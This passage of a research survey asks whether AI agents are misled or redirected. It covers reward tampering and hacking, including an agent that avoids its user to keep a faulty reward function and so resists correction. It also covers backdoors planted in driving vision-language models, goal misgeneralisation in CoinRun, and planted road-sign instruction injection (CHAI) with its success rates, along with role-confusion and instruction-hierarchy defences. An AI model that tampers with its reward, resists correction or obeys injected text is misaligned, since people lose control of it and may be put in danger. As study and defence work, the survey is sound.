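One diamond and one rock in the goal area should earn 1 − 1 = 0. If the agent avoids the user and flips d, each object is worth +1 and the two together earn 2. An ordinary reward-maximising agent therefore does best by flipping d and then collecting everything. In the diagram, a path runs from the agent's action through d to its later rewards, without passing through the position of any diamond.

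Whether this agent's goal has changed is debatable. It maximises observed reward both before and after it tampers. But the reward now favours a different state of the world, in which the goal area contains rocks as well as diamonds, so for someone who wanted only diamonds, the agent has redirected itself.

When planning, an ordinary agent scores each future state with the reward function that will be in force by then. One remedy is for the agent to score every future state with its current function instead, so that changing the function later no longer makes a plan look better. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation and trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber.

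An agent that foresees that its later choices will follow a later reward function has a reason to protect its present one, which can be unwelcome if the present one is faulty. In the grid, this agent avoids the user, keeps the faulty numbers and gathers rocks. An agent that instead plans as if it would always follow its present function has no reason to protect or change it. It doesn't avoid the user, so its reward function gets corrected and it gathers diamonds. The choice between these designs depends on whether the designers worry more about accidental changes to the reward or about an agent that resists correction.

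Another remedy is to make the intended reward something the agent must learn about but cannot influence. The user's feedback then serves only as information. In the grid, an agent that trusts the user goes straight to the user to find out what it should collect. It still has a reason to seek more information, which is usually welcome, but according to the paper, it might forcibly interrogate its user. The designers must also specify how feedback relates to what the user wants. If they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

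These guarantees depend on assumptions that a real system may not meet. One assumption is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can inspect the function, for example, an agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

### An agent that falsifies its own evidence

In the grid's other version, the reward function is correct and the agent cannot change it. The agent sees only four squares at a time, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. The agent can add a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens, by stepping on a special square. It earns the most reward by filling all four squares of its view with fakes and then looking at the goal area, without moving any real diamonds.

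An agent that tapes pictures to its own lens is manipulating its own evidence. It changes the observation function, the same part of the decision process that somebody changes by hiding a stop sign from a car's camera. But the agent can remember taping the pictures there, just as the car with the faulty GPS may know that it has not arrived. The agent's belief can therefore be true even though its reward function receives false evidence.

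An agent has less incentive to tamper with its reward function's sensor if it relies on the same sensor, because an agent that covers its own lens loses information it needs. If the sensors are separate, the agent can falsify the reward function's input and keep its own accurate.

The defence against input tampering uses this gap between what the agent believes and what the reward function receives. In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed calculating the reward from the agent's belief about the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that knows its diamonds are fake then gets no reward for them. The defence works only if the observations sometimes reveal where the real diamonds are and the reward function interprets the belief correctly. For example, suppose the agent stores its belief as two probabilities, 0.9 for one state and 0.1 for another. If a later version stores them in the opposite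 order, an unchanged reward function will reward the wrong state.

A belief-based reward also does not protect against an outsider. If someone else tapes the picture to the lens and the agent does not notice, the agent will have a false belief, and the reward calculated from it will be wrong.

Everitt and colleagues describe another defence, a reward based on the full history of actions and observations. In principle, such a reward can be given only when the agent completes the task as intended, which in the grid means moving up one step, then right one step, and stopping. But designers who already know the right moves could program them directly.

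### When the reward signal is wrong

A reward can be wrong without any tampering by the agent. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, model software bugs, faulty sensors, poorly chosen rewards and deliberate interference in the same way. They start from an ordinary Markov decision process, in which the agent can see the state of the world, and give each state s two rewards. The true reward Ṙ(s) reflects what the designers want, and the observed reward R̂(s) is what the agent receives. A corruption function C links them:

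R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)).

In states where the reward signal is accurate, C_s leaves the true reward unchanged. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In that state, C_s maps every true reward to an observed reward of 1, the maximum.

In 2016, an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and it scored highly while losing every race. Nobody had interfered with the score, but it was a poor measure of what the designers wanted. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), Skalse and colleagues precisely defined this kind of mismatch in 2022. They call a stand-in reward "hackable" if it ranks some policy above another that is better by the true reward.

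Without further information, an agent cannot solve this problem by learning. The 2017 paper proves this by pairing each possible world with a mirror image, in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function changes to keep the observed rewards the same. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, so a higher reward in one means a lower reward in the other. So if every reward function and every form of corruption is possible, no policy can have a worst-case shortfall less than half that of the worst policy. In the robot example, the robot cannot tell whether the false reward is the one for the shower or the one for baking cakes.

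A corrupted reward can change an agent's goal or mislead the agent about that goal, depending on how the agent uses the reward. Everitt and colleagues consider one agent that maximises the observed reward and another that maximises its best estimate of the true reward. Corruption changes what the first agent pursues. The second keeps its goal but has false evidence about what fulfils it. The second agent may do little better than the first, because even under strong simplifying assumptions, Everitt and colleagues show that an agent that tries to correct for the corruption can still do almost as badly as possible.

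Agents do better when they can learn about the reward from a source that bypasses the corrupted signal, such as human stories about good behaviour. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) proves that the problem is also solvable if the corruption is "spiky", which roughly means that false rewards differ sharply from those of neighbouring states. The paper's algorithm found the corrupt states in two simple grid worlds and still learned the best policy. The robot's shower might well be spiky, but a score that is slightly wrong everywhere would not be.

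### Responses planted during training

An attacker can also corrupt a model before it is deployed. In a *backdoor* attack, they train the model to respond in a chosen way when a particular cue, the trigger, appears. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests may not reveal the backdoor. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) even reports that its backdoored vision-language model outperformed the unattacked one on most measures of normal performance.

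An attacker doesn't always need access to the model. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) considers an attacker who can alter only the recordings of expert behaviour that a system learns to copy. In its example, such an attack could make a car accelerate at a red light.

Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, studied how a dishonest supplier could corrupt a vision-language model that advises a car. They trained such models to recommend sudden acceleration or braking when an everyday object appeared in an image. One model recommended sudden acceleration for 92 per cent of real photographs of people holding a red balloon. Its scores on two general tests of visual question answering barely changed. The researchers measured the model's advice, not the movements of a car.

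The attacker has already changed how the model responds to a person holding a balloon. Like the physical attacks on signs and sensors, this attack uses something in the scene, but the balloon doesn't mislead the model about the world. A person really is holding it, and the camera records it correctly.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) describe an even clearer case in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*. They studied driving agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded trips, and assumed that an attacker, such as an outside labelling company, could alter some of the recorded actions and rewards. In the main example, the trigger is two cars overtaking the victim at the same time, which makes it suddenly turn left. The experiments took place in a simulator, where the other cars actually made those movements and the victim's sensors reported them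 accurately. Better sensors would not help this car, and might make it recognise the trigger more reliably.

An attack triggered by a cue in the environment is therefore evidence manipulation only if the cue gives the agent false information, rather than setting off a change that somebody made to the agent earlier. Removing the cue stops the bad behaviour in both cases, so doing that is not enough to distinguish them. Accurate information corrects a car that missed a hidden sign, but a model with a backdoor may itself need repair. Ni and colleagues found that further training on 3,000 clean examples could reduce their attack's success rate to as low as zero, but this took about as much work as training a clean model.

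### Planted goals and planted errors

A backdoor can plant a false belief in a system without changing its goal. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) attacked a driving system that has two learned parts. A world model predicts the next few video frames, and a planner uses an internal version of that prediction to plan the car's path. They added a small share of altered clips to the world model's training data, so that it predicted that a particular kind of delivery rider, visible in the current frames, would vanish from the road. They trained the planner only on clean examples.

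The planted error usually affected the plan. In scenes with the rider, the altered world model left the rider out of all four predicted frames 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with 18.8 per cent for a clean model. With the altered model, the system planned to drive on when it should have slowed or yielded in 90.3 per cent of cases, compared with 17.5 per cent with the clean model. Both errors occurred together in 86.2 per cent of cases, compared with 12.5 per cent with the clean model.

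The backdoor misleads the agent without falsifying its evidence. The camera shows the rider, and the planner still avoids riders that appear in its prediction. The attacker has corrupted the car's transition model, whereas hiding a sign makes its observation model wrong. Both attacks lead to a false belief, but only the backdoor requires access to training.

The figures leave some doubt about exactly how the error spreads. They imply that the system drove on about 93 per cent of the time when the rider vanished from the whole prediction, but also in roughly half of the few cases where the rider remained in at least one predicted frame. The planner uses the world model's internal representation, not the finished video, so the representation may be wrong even when the video looks partly right. The attack was also less specific than intended. A rider in different clothing set off the full chain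 of errors 24.6 per cent of the time, about twice the clean model's rate with the original rider. Shuai and colleagues tested one open-source system and one trigger, and they did not measure collisions.

The balloon attack is closer to a planted action. The researchers prepared its training examples by changing the recommended action and keeping the rest of the model's answer. For example, an answer that had advised slowing down to keep a safe distance from a traffic cone now advised braking suddenly for the same reason. For one of the two models they tested, the standard training method also leaves the vision encoder, the part that first processes the image, unchanged. The model therefore did not have to learn to misperceive the cone. Its internal picture of the scene may still have become less accurate, because training changed later parts of the network.

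An attack can plant an action without planting a goal. A car with the goal of hitting pedestrians would presumably steer towards them if accelerating were not enough, whereas a model that has learned only to say "accelerate" when it sees a balloon would not. We can be sure only that the model's policy has changed. The attack by Chen and colleagues comes closer to changing a goal because it alters the rewards the agent learns from as well as the actions. Even so, a sudden left turn could be a fixed response, and showing that it reflects a goal would require evidence that the car pursues the same result by other means.

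A delay is harder still to classify, because a model that gives the right answer too late has no obvious false belief about the road and no obvious new goal. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, trained models to begin their answers with long, irrelevant text when a faint reflection appeared in the image. The correct answer could still follow, but perhaps too late for a moving car. For one model and trigger, the average answer grew from 176.7 to 228.8 words. The attack worked in 0 to 46 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the reflection and the text.

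### The right reward and the wrong goal

An agent can learn the wrong goal even if its reward is correct and nobody has tampered with its training. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*. In a new situation, the agent remains capable but pursues something other than what its designers rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard demonstration, using a simple video game called CoinRun.

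The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward throughout training, so the agent couldn't learn the difference from the reward.

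The CoinRun agent scored badly even though the measure was a good one, unlike the boat race agent, which scored highly because its measure was flawed. The CoinRun failure also differs from a failure of capability, in which an agent gets stuck or runs into an enemy.

Langosco's group formalised that last distinction using the agents-and-devices method of Orseau, McGill and Legg. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system's path is, on average, more probable for an agent pursuing some reward than for a device, which pursues none, but the system earns little of the intended reward. In a small grid world, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a system heading for the goal's old location was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for a system that got stuck when its starting point moved.

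The definition doesn't specify what counts as low reward, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* points out. Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments, and they did not apply it to CoinRun.

Another experiment makes it less likely that the CoinRun result came from a false belief, with the agent wanting the coin but expecting it to be at the wall. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, it kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. An agent looking for a coin it expected there would have had a reason to stop.

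The same experiment makes it harder to say that the agent has a single goal. The agent's network had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward each situation would bring. The designers had rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, but the actor went right and the critic gave its highest values to positions at the wall. A visible coin made no clear difference to those values.

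Agents learned different wrong goals in other games. In one, an agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which required a key, but it learned to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself. It had trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers put it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although it needed only half of them.

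### Later work on CoinRun's problem

More varied training helps, and sometimes a little variety makes a difference. In the original study, placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level could find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent using a method called ACE learned to go for the coin after seeing levels with coins in new places, even though it received no information about the reward in those levels.

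*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) explains why ordinary training can leave an agent with the wrong goal. In its example, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the corner of a maze. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1 per cent of the training mazes, and each maze is worth at most 1 point, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 points on average. Training that stops once a policy is within 0.02 points of the best can therefore end with this mouse, which will fail nearly every time if the cheese is nearly always elsewhere after deployment.

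The theorem shows only that the wrong goal can survive training. In CoinRun, varying just 2 per cent of the training levels made a large difference.

The proposed remedy is to train the agent against an adversary that chooses the mazes. The adversary looks for mazes with the greatest *regret*, the gap between what the agent earns and what the best policy would earn. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps placing the cheese away from the corner, so a mistake that is rare in ordinary training becomes frequent. The paper proves that if a policy comes within a small margin of the best possible result against this adversary, it is within the same margin of the best policy in any mix of the available mazes. In grid-world experiments, existing methods based on this idea reduced goal misgeneralisation but did not always remove it.

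The proof assumes that the reward is reliable in the unusual mazes too. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such cases. If they are, the adversary would concentrate training on situations where the reward is least reliable, and the agent could learn a corrupted goal instead of a misgeneralised one.

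## When a car obeys a planted sign, was it misled or redirected?

A driving system built on a vision-language model can read words in a street scene, including facts, such as "low bridge", and orders, such as "stop". Both reach the model in the same camera image, so a planted false sign may change the car's information about the road, its goal, or both. A mirror that hides a traffic cone gives the car false information, while a backdoor changes the model before the car sets off. A car that reads a planted sign correctly and then follows it is harder to classify as misled or redirected.

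*Instruction injection* means placing text in an agent's input that the agent treats as a command, although the writer has no authority to give it one. It was first a problem for chatbots and software assistants, which may read such text in a web page or an email. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested it on drones and cars.

### What the planted signs achieved

The attacker in CHAI can only show readable text to the camera. They cannot touch the vehicle, break into its software or alter captured images. Beforehand, they can query the same model and see its answers, but not its inner workings. They also know the vehicle's task and the developer's standing instructions to the model. Burbano and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that such details often appear in product documents or leak.

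The group tested two models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL2.5, on three main tasks. In the driving task, a system called DriveLM takes six camera views, answers a series of questions about the scene and names an action. In a typical scene, the car is waiting for pedestrians to cross and the attacker wants it to move. In the landing task, a drone in an emergency must choose between an empty roof and a crowded one. In the tracking task, a drone searches for a particular police car and the attacker wants it to follow a decoy. The researchers also put a small robot car in a university corridor, where a second vehicle blocked its way.

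The paper counts an attack as successful if the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. It reports success rates of up to 95.5 per cent in aerial tracking, 81.8 per cent in driving and 72.8 per cent in drone landing, and at least 87 per cent on the robot car. However, its detailed results for tracking show 92.0 and 92.5 per cent, and UC Santa Cruz's announcement, *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, gives 68.1 per cent for landing. The robot-car figure applies only to GPT-4o and comes from photographs of the scene under varied conditions, so it is best read as a rate of wrong commands, not of collisions.

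The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's answer with and without a planted sign. The results for the three main tasks come from scenes that were not used to design the signs.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, planted sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, planted sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
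| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Robot car, two set-ups | 4.3% | 87.8% and 92.5% | 17.4% | 54.3% and 42.1% |

InternVL gave the attacker's answer in a third of the driving scenes even without a sign, so the sign raised that rate by only about 18 percentage points, compared with about 80 for GPT-4o. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was easier to attack in new scenes because it reads text better.

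The landing task also ran as a continuous flight in a simulator, which tests the whole system, not just single answers. The drone landed on the safe roof every time without the sign, but went to the unsafe roof in 92 per cent of runs when the sign was present.

### An attack on perception or on commands?

Burbano and colleagues contrast their work with attacks on perception, such as the road markings that made a lane-centring system lose its lane. In the newer designs, a language model writes a short text command and a controller carries it out. CHAI targets that command, at what the paper calls the *command layer*.

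This contrast identifies where in the system the error appears, but not whether the car's goal changed. A car that misses a hidden stop sign also issues the wrong command, because it has a false belief about the junction.

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) classifies the CHAI experiment differently, sorting attacks by the first thing in the system that becomes untrustworthy. If an attacker disturbs the light or the pixels, the sensor signal becomes untrustworthy first. In CHAI, the camera works properly and the model reads the text correctly, so the survey places the fault in the authority the model gives the text. The survey also separates the integrity of facts from the integrity of instructions. An attacker who forges an object's position doesn't need to give any orders, because a planner following its original instruction will then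 produce the wrong plan.

Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, count CHAI as deception at the level of perception. The models in CHAI are asked what the vehicle should do, and no user has given them a conflicting instruction. On this view, CHAI shows that planted text can trick a model about a scene, but it doesn't show whom the model obeys when a sign conflicts with the user's instructions.

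### Three readings of the same mistake

Suppose a car is waiting at a crossing, reads a planted sign and drives on. There are at least three accounts of what the sign did, and they predict different things.

| Reading | What the sign changed | What should make the car stop again | What else to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief about the road | the car's estimate of whether the way is clear | accurate information about the road | the sign has less effect when the car can plainly see the danger |
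| False belief about authority | the car's estimate of who is giving the order | learning that nobody with authority put up the sign | signs that look official work better |
| Replaced goal | what the car is trying to achieve | neither of these facts | the car keeps pursuing the sign's aim by other means, even after the sign is out of view |

On the first two readings the car is a misled agent, and on the last it is a redirected one.

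The tracking and landing tasks are best explained by a false belief about the world. The planted text falsely described a car or a roof, so a model that believed it would choose wrongly while still trying to find the police car or land safely. In the landing simulation, the model's output justified its choice of roof by citing "a clear indication that it is safe to land".

The driving tasks are harder to explain this way, because the text was an instruction and the danger was visible. With the robot car, GPT-4o noted that moving forward could cause a collision but recommended it anyway, saying that the sign suggested this was safe. That reasoning treats the sign as evidence about the road that outweighs what the camera showed.

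In a street scene, the model still identified the pedestrians and other vehicles, but justified a left turn by saying it was following the traffic signal. This seems more like a mistake about the sign's authority than about what was in the scene. In another test with a genuine stop sign in view, GPT-4o obeyed the stop sign when there was no planted sign, but followed the planted sign when there was one.

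These explanations are weak evidence, because a model's stated reason may not be what caused its answer. Models with the red-balloon backdoor were trained to give the usual safety reason for a dangerous action.

There is also a limit to what a mistake about authority can explain. Suppose the invented car from the earlier junction reaches a crossing, with the same costs of 100 for driving on wrongly, here if pedestrians are there, and 5 for stopping. Ignoring a genuine order to proceed costs a further 20. If p is the car's belief that pedestrians are there and q is its belief that the order is genuine, the expected costs are

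driving on: 100p

stopping: 5 + 20q.

Without an order, the car drives on only if p is below 0.05. If it is 90 per cent sure that the order is genuine, it drives on whenever p is below 0.23. Even if it is certain, the threshold rises only to 0.25, so it stops when it sees the pedestrians and p is 0.98.

A false belief about a sign's authority can therefore change what a car does when the right action is unclear, but it cannot make a car that gives safety sensible weight drive into people it has clearly seen. A car that does so must have another false belief, such as that whoever put up the sign knows the pedestrians are about to move, or its designers must have ranked obedience above safety, or its goal must have changed.

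CHAI offers little direct evidence that the signs changed the model's goal. In most of its tests, the model gave one answer to one scene, so the results can't show whether it would have kept trying to do what the sign said after the sign was gone.

### The same words, a different answer

Burbano and colleagues show two pictures of one driving scene that differ only in how the sign looks, with the same text in both. DriveLM correctly stopped in one and drove on in the other. One pair of pictures could be a coincidence, since these models can answer the same question differently each time, but appearance also mattered across many trials. With GPT-4o, signs in a plain style worked 25.5 per cent of the time in the landing task, compared with 72.8 per cent for the full attack. The gap was smaller in driving (66.2 and 84.2 per cent) and smallest in tracking (86.5 and 92.0 per cent).

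The comparison probably overstates the effect of appearance. The plain-style trials used every phrase on the group's list, while the full attack used a selected phrase, so part of each gap may come from the wording.

Even so, simple obedience doesn't explain the result well. An agent that does whatever it reads should respond to both versions of a sign if it can read both. Poor legibility might explain some of the failures, but most of the seven models Chang and colleagues tested could detect more than 80 per cent of the text in an image and still seldom acted on it.

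A false belief that the signs had authority could explain the difference if the successful ones looked more official, since people also judge road signs partly by colour and shape. The paper does not test this. A replaced goal explains the result less well, because it is unclear why a sign's colour would affect whether the car adopts the order as its own goal.

The sign may also have influenced the answer without giving the model any definite belief or goal. The meaning of the words clearly played a part, since the choice of words mattered more than their appearance and the attack also worked in Chinese and Spanish. On another model, an image patch without a readable message raised the success rate in the landing task only from 0 to 10 per cent. But the appearance of the words mattered too, and nobody knows why. Alvaro Cardenas, one of the project's leaders, told UC Santa Cruz that the model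 is a black box that "sometimes gives one answer, and sometimes it gives another answer".

### Goals that an agent learns from evidence

The three readings assume that a car's goal is separate from its evidence. Some agents are meant to learn their goal from evidence, and for them the boundary between being misled and being redirected is less obvious.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described such an agent in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Researchers now often call their set-up an *assistance game*. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on the state s, the human's action aᴴ, the robot's action aᴿ and a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises these as it watches the human:

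P(θ | what the human did) ∝ P(what the human did | θ) × P(θ).

The paper shows that the game can be rewritten as a partially observable Markov decision process whose hidden state includes θ, which represents what the human wants. The robot then has to estimate θ just as it might estimate its own position in a corridor.

Suppose a robotaxi assigns equal probability to its passenger wanting the airport or the station. It then receives a message that nine in ten airport passengers would send, but only one in ten station passengers would. The probability that the passenger wants the airport rises to 0.9, so the taxi heads there. If a stranger forged the message, the taxi is driving to a destination its passenger never chose.

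The taxi was misled, but its *final goal*, which it pursues for its own sake, is still to take the passenger where they want to go. Driving to the airport is a *subgoal*, which it adopted because of what it believes about the passenger. When the passenger corrects it, the taxi turns round.

Manipulating an agent's evidence always changes its subgoals. A car that misses a stop sign drops the subgoal of stopping, and a drone that misjudges a roof takes on the subgoal of landing there. If every such change counted as goal corruption, no agent would count as merely misled. An agent is redirected only if the attack changes a goal that it does not derive from its other goals and beliefs.

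False evidence can still produce a lasting change of goal. Some systems estimate what people want once, during training, and then pursue that estimate without revising it. A message forged during training would affect the final goal. An agent that keeps learning can also get stuck with a wrong estimate. If it ever assigns the true θ a probability of zero, Bayes' rule will keep it at zero whatever the human does next. And if an attacker controls everything the agent hears about the human, the agent will never receive the evidence that could correct it.

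The 2016 model also leaves out the problem of identifying who is behind a planted sign. Its robot watches one human and can always identify that human's actions, so a robotaxi of this kind would not mistake a stranger's poster for its passenger's wishes. A language model, however, has to work out whose words it is reading.

### Whose words does the model think it is reading?

Developers mark each passage in a language model's input with a role, such as developer, user or tool (outside material like web pages). The model should follow its user's commands but treat a web page only as information. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked inside several models to see whether these markers work.

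The researchers trained simple classifiers to estimate, from a model's internal activity, which role it was assigning to a passage. The training passages differed between roles only in their markers, so the classifiers could learn only the markers' effect. The researchers then marked text written in the style of a user as coming from a tool. Across four models, the classifiers still gave the user role an average probability of 76 to 88 per cent and the tool role at most 20 per cent, so the models had gone by the text's style rather than its marker.

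This confusion also predicted behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the command succeeded 2 per cent of the time when the model's internal activity least resembled its response to a user, and 70 per cent of the time when the resemblance was strongest. Ye and colleagues conclude that this is a failure of perception, which supports the view that the agent is trying to obey the right person but is wrong about who is speaking.

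The result supports that reading, at least for text. The four models were of moderate size, and none was driving. The classifiers show only that two kinds of activity resemble each other, not that the model has a belief about authority. Still, the result may help explain the signs, because a sign's appearance could affect a driving system in the way a sentence's style affects these models.

Other failures need a different explanation. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) gave models conflicting instructions of different rank and used the models' written reasoning to find where each failure began. A model could miss the relevant instruction, rank the instructions wrongly, or rank them correctly but still disobey the higher-ranked one. On safety tasks, Qwen3.6 failed mostly by ranking the instructions wrongly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed less often on these tasks,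 mostly by disobeying the higher-ranked instruction after ranking them correctly.

In one example, a model wrote that its answer must not contain a secret code, but the answer contained it. Nothing in its reasoning suggests a false belief about who was in charge, and there is no sign of a new goal. This case resembles GPT-4o's advice to the robot car, which followed a correct warning about a collision.

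### Keeping instructions apart from data

If the problem is that orders and facts share one channel, an obvious remedy is to separate them. Conventional software does this by marking some regions of memory as data that the computer must never run as code. Language models usually rely instead on role labels and written warnings, which "do not create a hard security boundary" (*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

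One approach is to train models to respect the roles. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini to rank system instructions first, followed by those of the developer, the user and the tools, and to follow a lower-ranked instruction only where it is compatible with the higher ones. During training, another model kept generating new conflicts designed to make GPT-5-Mini fail. Its average score for resisting such conflicts rose from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent over 16 benchmarks. Against people who adapted their attacks as they went, it rose from 63.8 to 88.2 per cent, so roughly one attempt in eight still worked.

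This ranking does not fit a car well. If the camera counts as a tool, a stop sign ranks below a passenger's request to hurry. The developer could add a top-ranked rule that the car must obey road signs, but the car would then have to judge which signs are genuine.

A second approach changes how the model represents its input. Language models turn each token, a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Normally a word has the same embedding in an instruction as in data, such as a document. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embeddings of all data tokens by a fixed amount, so that the model can distinguish instructions from data from its first layer. The paper measures whether models carry out a stray instruction when it appears among their instructions but ignore it when it appears in the data. Scores rose by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points,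 depending on the model.

The models also became harder to attack, although they had no special safety training. On one benchmark of instructions hidden in text, the average success rate of attacks fell from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent. On another, it fell only from 45 to 36 per cent. The method assumes that the system can identify the role of each token when it arrives. A car cannot treat everything its camera captures as data, the way an email program can treat every incoming message.

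Even an email's role can depend on the task. Kariyappa and Suh give the example of an email in which someone asks when a product will be released. The email is data if the user wants a summary of the inbox, but it also carries a request to act on if the user wants the assistant to reply to new emails.

There may be a limit to what any method of this kind can guarantee. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider models that process trusted and untrusted text together. They ask how often the best possible test would misjudge the source of a passage from the model's internal representation alone. If both sources are equally common, the error rate is

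½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations are. It is 1 if they do not overlap at all and 0 if they are identical. At a distance of 0.9, even the best test is wrong 5 per cent of the time.

Orders and documents share a vocabulary, so they certainly overlap at the level of single words. The paper assumes, but does not prove, that they also overlap in the model's later layers, which combine each word with its context. The theorem rules out only a perfect guarantee, so defences could still work nearly all the time.

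Pant and colleagues want to guarantee that permission decisions depend on what untrusted text means, not on how it is encoded. They define this property for token sequences, but it also bears on CHAI, because a driving system that obeys a sign in one colour but not in another violates the same principle.

The theorem does not cover designs that force the separation from outside, such as separate encoders for trusted and untrusted material or an independent program that decides which actions the model may take. Waymo's separate layer for checking trajectories resembles such a program. If a planted sign led the language model to give bad advice, the resulting trajectory would still have to pass that check.

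A less demanding safeguard is to have a model check itself. Kariyappa and Suh found that a model often detects a conflict between instructions when asked only about that, even if it misses the same conflict during a task. In one test, a model obeyed the higher-ranked instruction 61.7 per cent of the time after a short conversation and never after a longer one, but it detected the conflict almost perfectly in both cases. When GPT-5.3 reviewed itself, its violations fell by up to 86 per cent against fixed attacks, but by only 45 per cent against attacks that adapted to the defence. The more thorough form of review also requires a finished draft, which a moving car may not have time to produce and check.

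### Road signs are supposed to give orders

All of these methods treat outside text as something to read but not obey. That would be dangerous on a road, where a car has to obey signs, signals and people directing traffic, sometimes over its passenger's instructions.

A car can follow such orders without its goal changing. If its goal includes obeying traffic law, a real stop sign informs it of what the law requires at that junction. A counterfeit misinforms it about the same thing, just as hiding the real sign would. On this account, a car that obeys a convincing counterfeit has been misled, even though the sign is phrased as an order. The account fits less well when the text is on something no traffic authority would use, or instructs the car to drive at people it can see.

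Chang and colleagues tested agents with instructions in images, some that they should follow and some that they should not. The same direction to turn can lead a car around a roadblock or over a cliff, so they classified instructions by their consequences, not their wording. Their main tests used image editing and household robot tasks. In one comparison, GPT-5 followed none of the harmful instructions. This was mostly because it ignored text in the images altogether, following only 3.7 per cent of the helpful instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 11.5 per cent of the harmful instructions and 9.3 per cent of the helpful ones.

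In the group's remedy, one model lists the instructions visible in the scene, another decides whether they should override the user's request, and a third makes the plan. GPT-5 then followed 97 per cent of the helpful instructions and still none of the harmful ones. Five of the other six models followed at least 90 per cent of the helpful ones, but DeepSeek-VL followed only 38 per cent. Because the remedy separates reading an instruction from deciding whether to act on it, no one has to label the text in advance.

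Burbano and colleagues also reject ignoring text altogether. They point to videos of self-driving cars struggling to understand flaggers, the workers who direct traffic around roadworks, and argue that a robot must judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its surroundings and mission. They are sceptical of requiring signs to be authenticated, since this works in a household with a known set of people but not on a public street. Cardenas's group nevertheless plans to explore ways of authenticating written instructions. A detailed map could already provide some confirmation of permanent signs, but temporary signs and flaggers are the most likely to be missing from it.

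## Can behaviour show whether an agent was misled or redirected?

Several explanations fit a car that obeys a planted sign, and the same is true of much simpler failures. When the invented car at the junction drives past a stop sign, we can infer only that its belief in the sign multiplied by its penalty for passing one is less than 5. That holds for both the misled car and the redirected car, but it would also hold for a car with a belief of 0.5 and a penalty of 9, or 0.2 and 20, or countless other combinations.

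Watching more choices doesn't necessarily help. Suppose testers vary how much the car loses by stopping, to find where it switches from stopping to driving on. That point equals the belief times the penalty, which is 2 for the car with the hidden sign and 3.92 for the car with the reduced penalty. Many combinations of belief and penalty could produce either number.

The testers learn more if they repeat the test after making each car certain that the sign is there. The switching point then equals the car's penalty, which is 100 for the misled car and 4 for the redirected one. Dividing the switching point from the first test by this penalty gives the car's original belief that the sign was there, 0.02 for the misled car and 0.98 for the redirected one. But this works only if the car always picks the option with the lowest expected cost, which the testers have to assume.

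### A theorem about goals and planning

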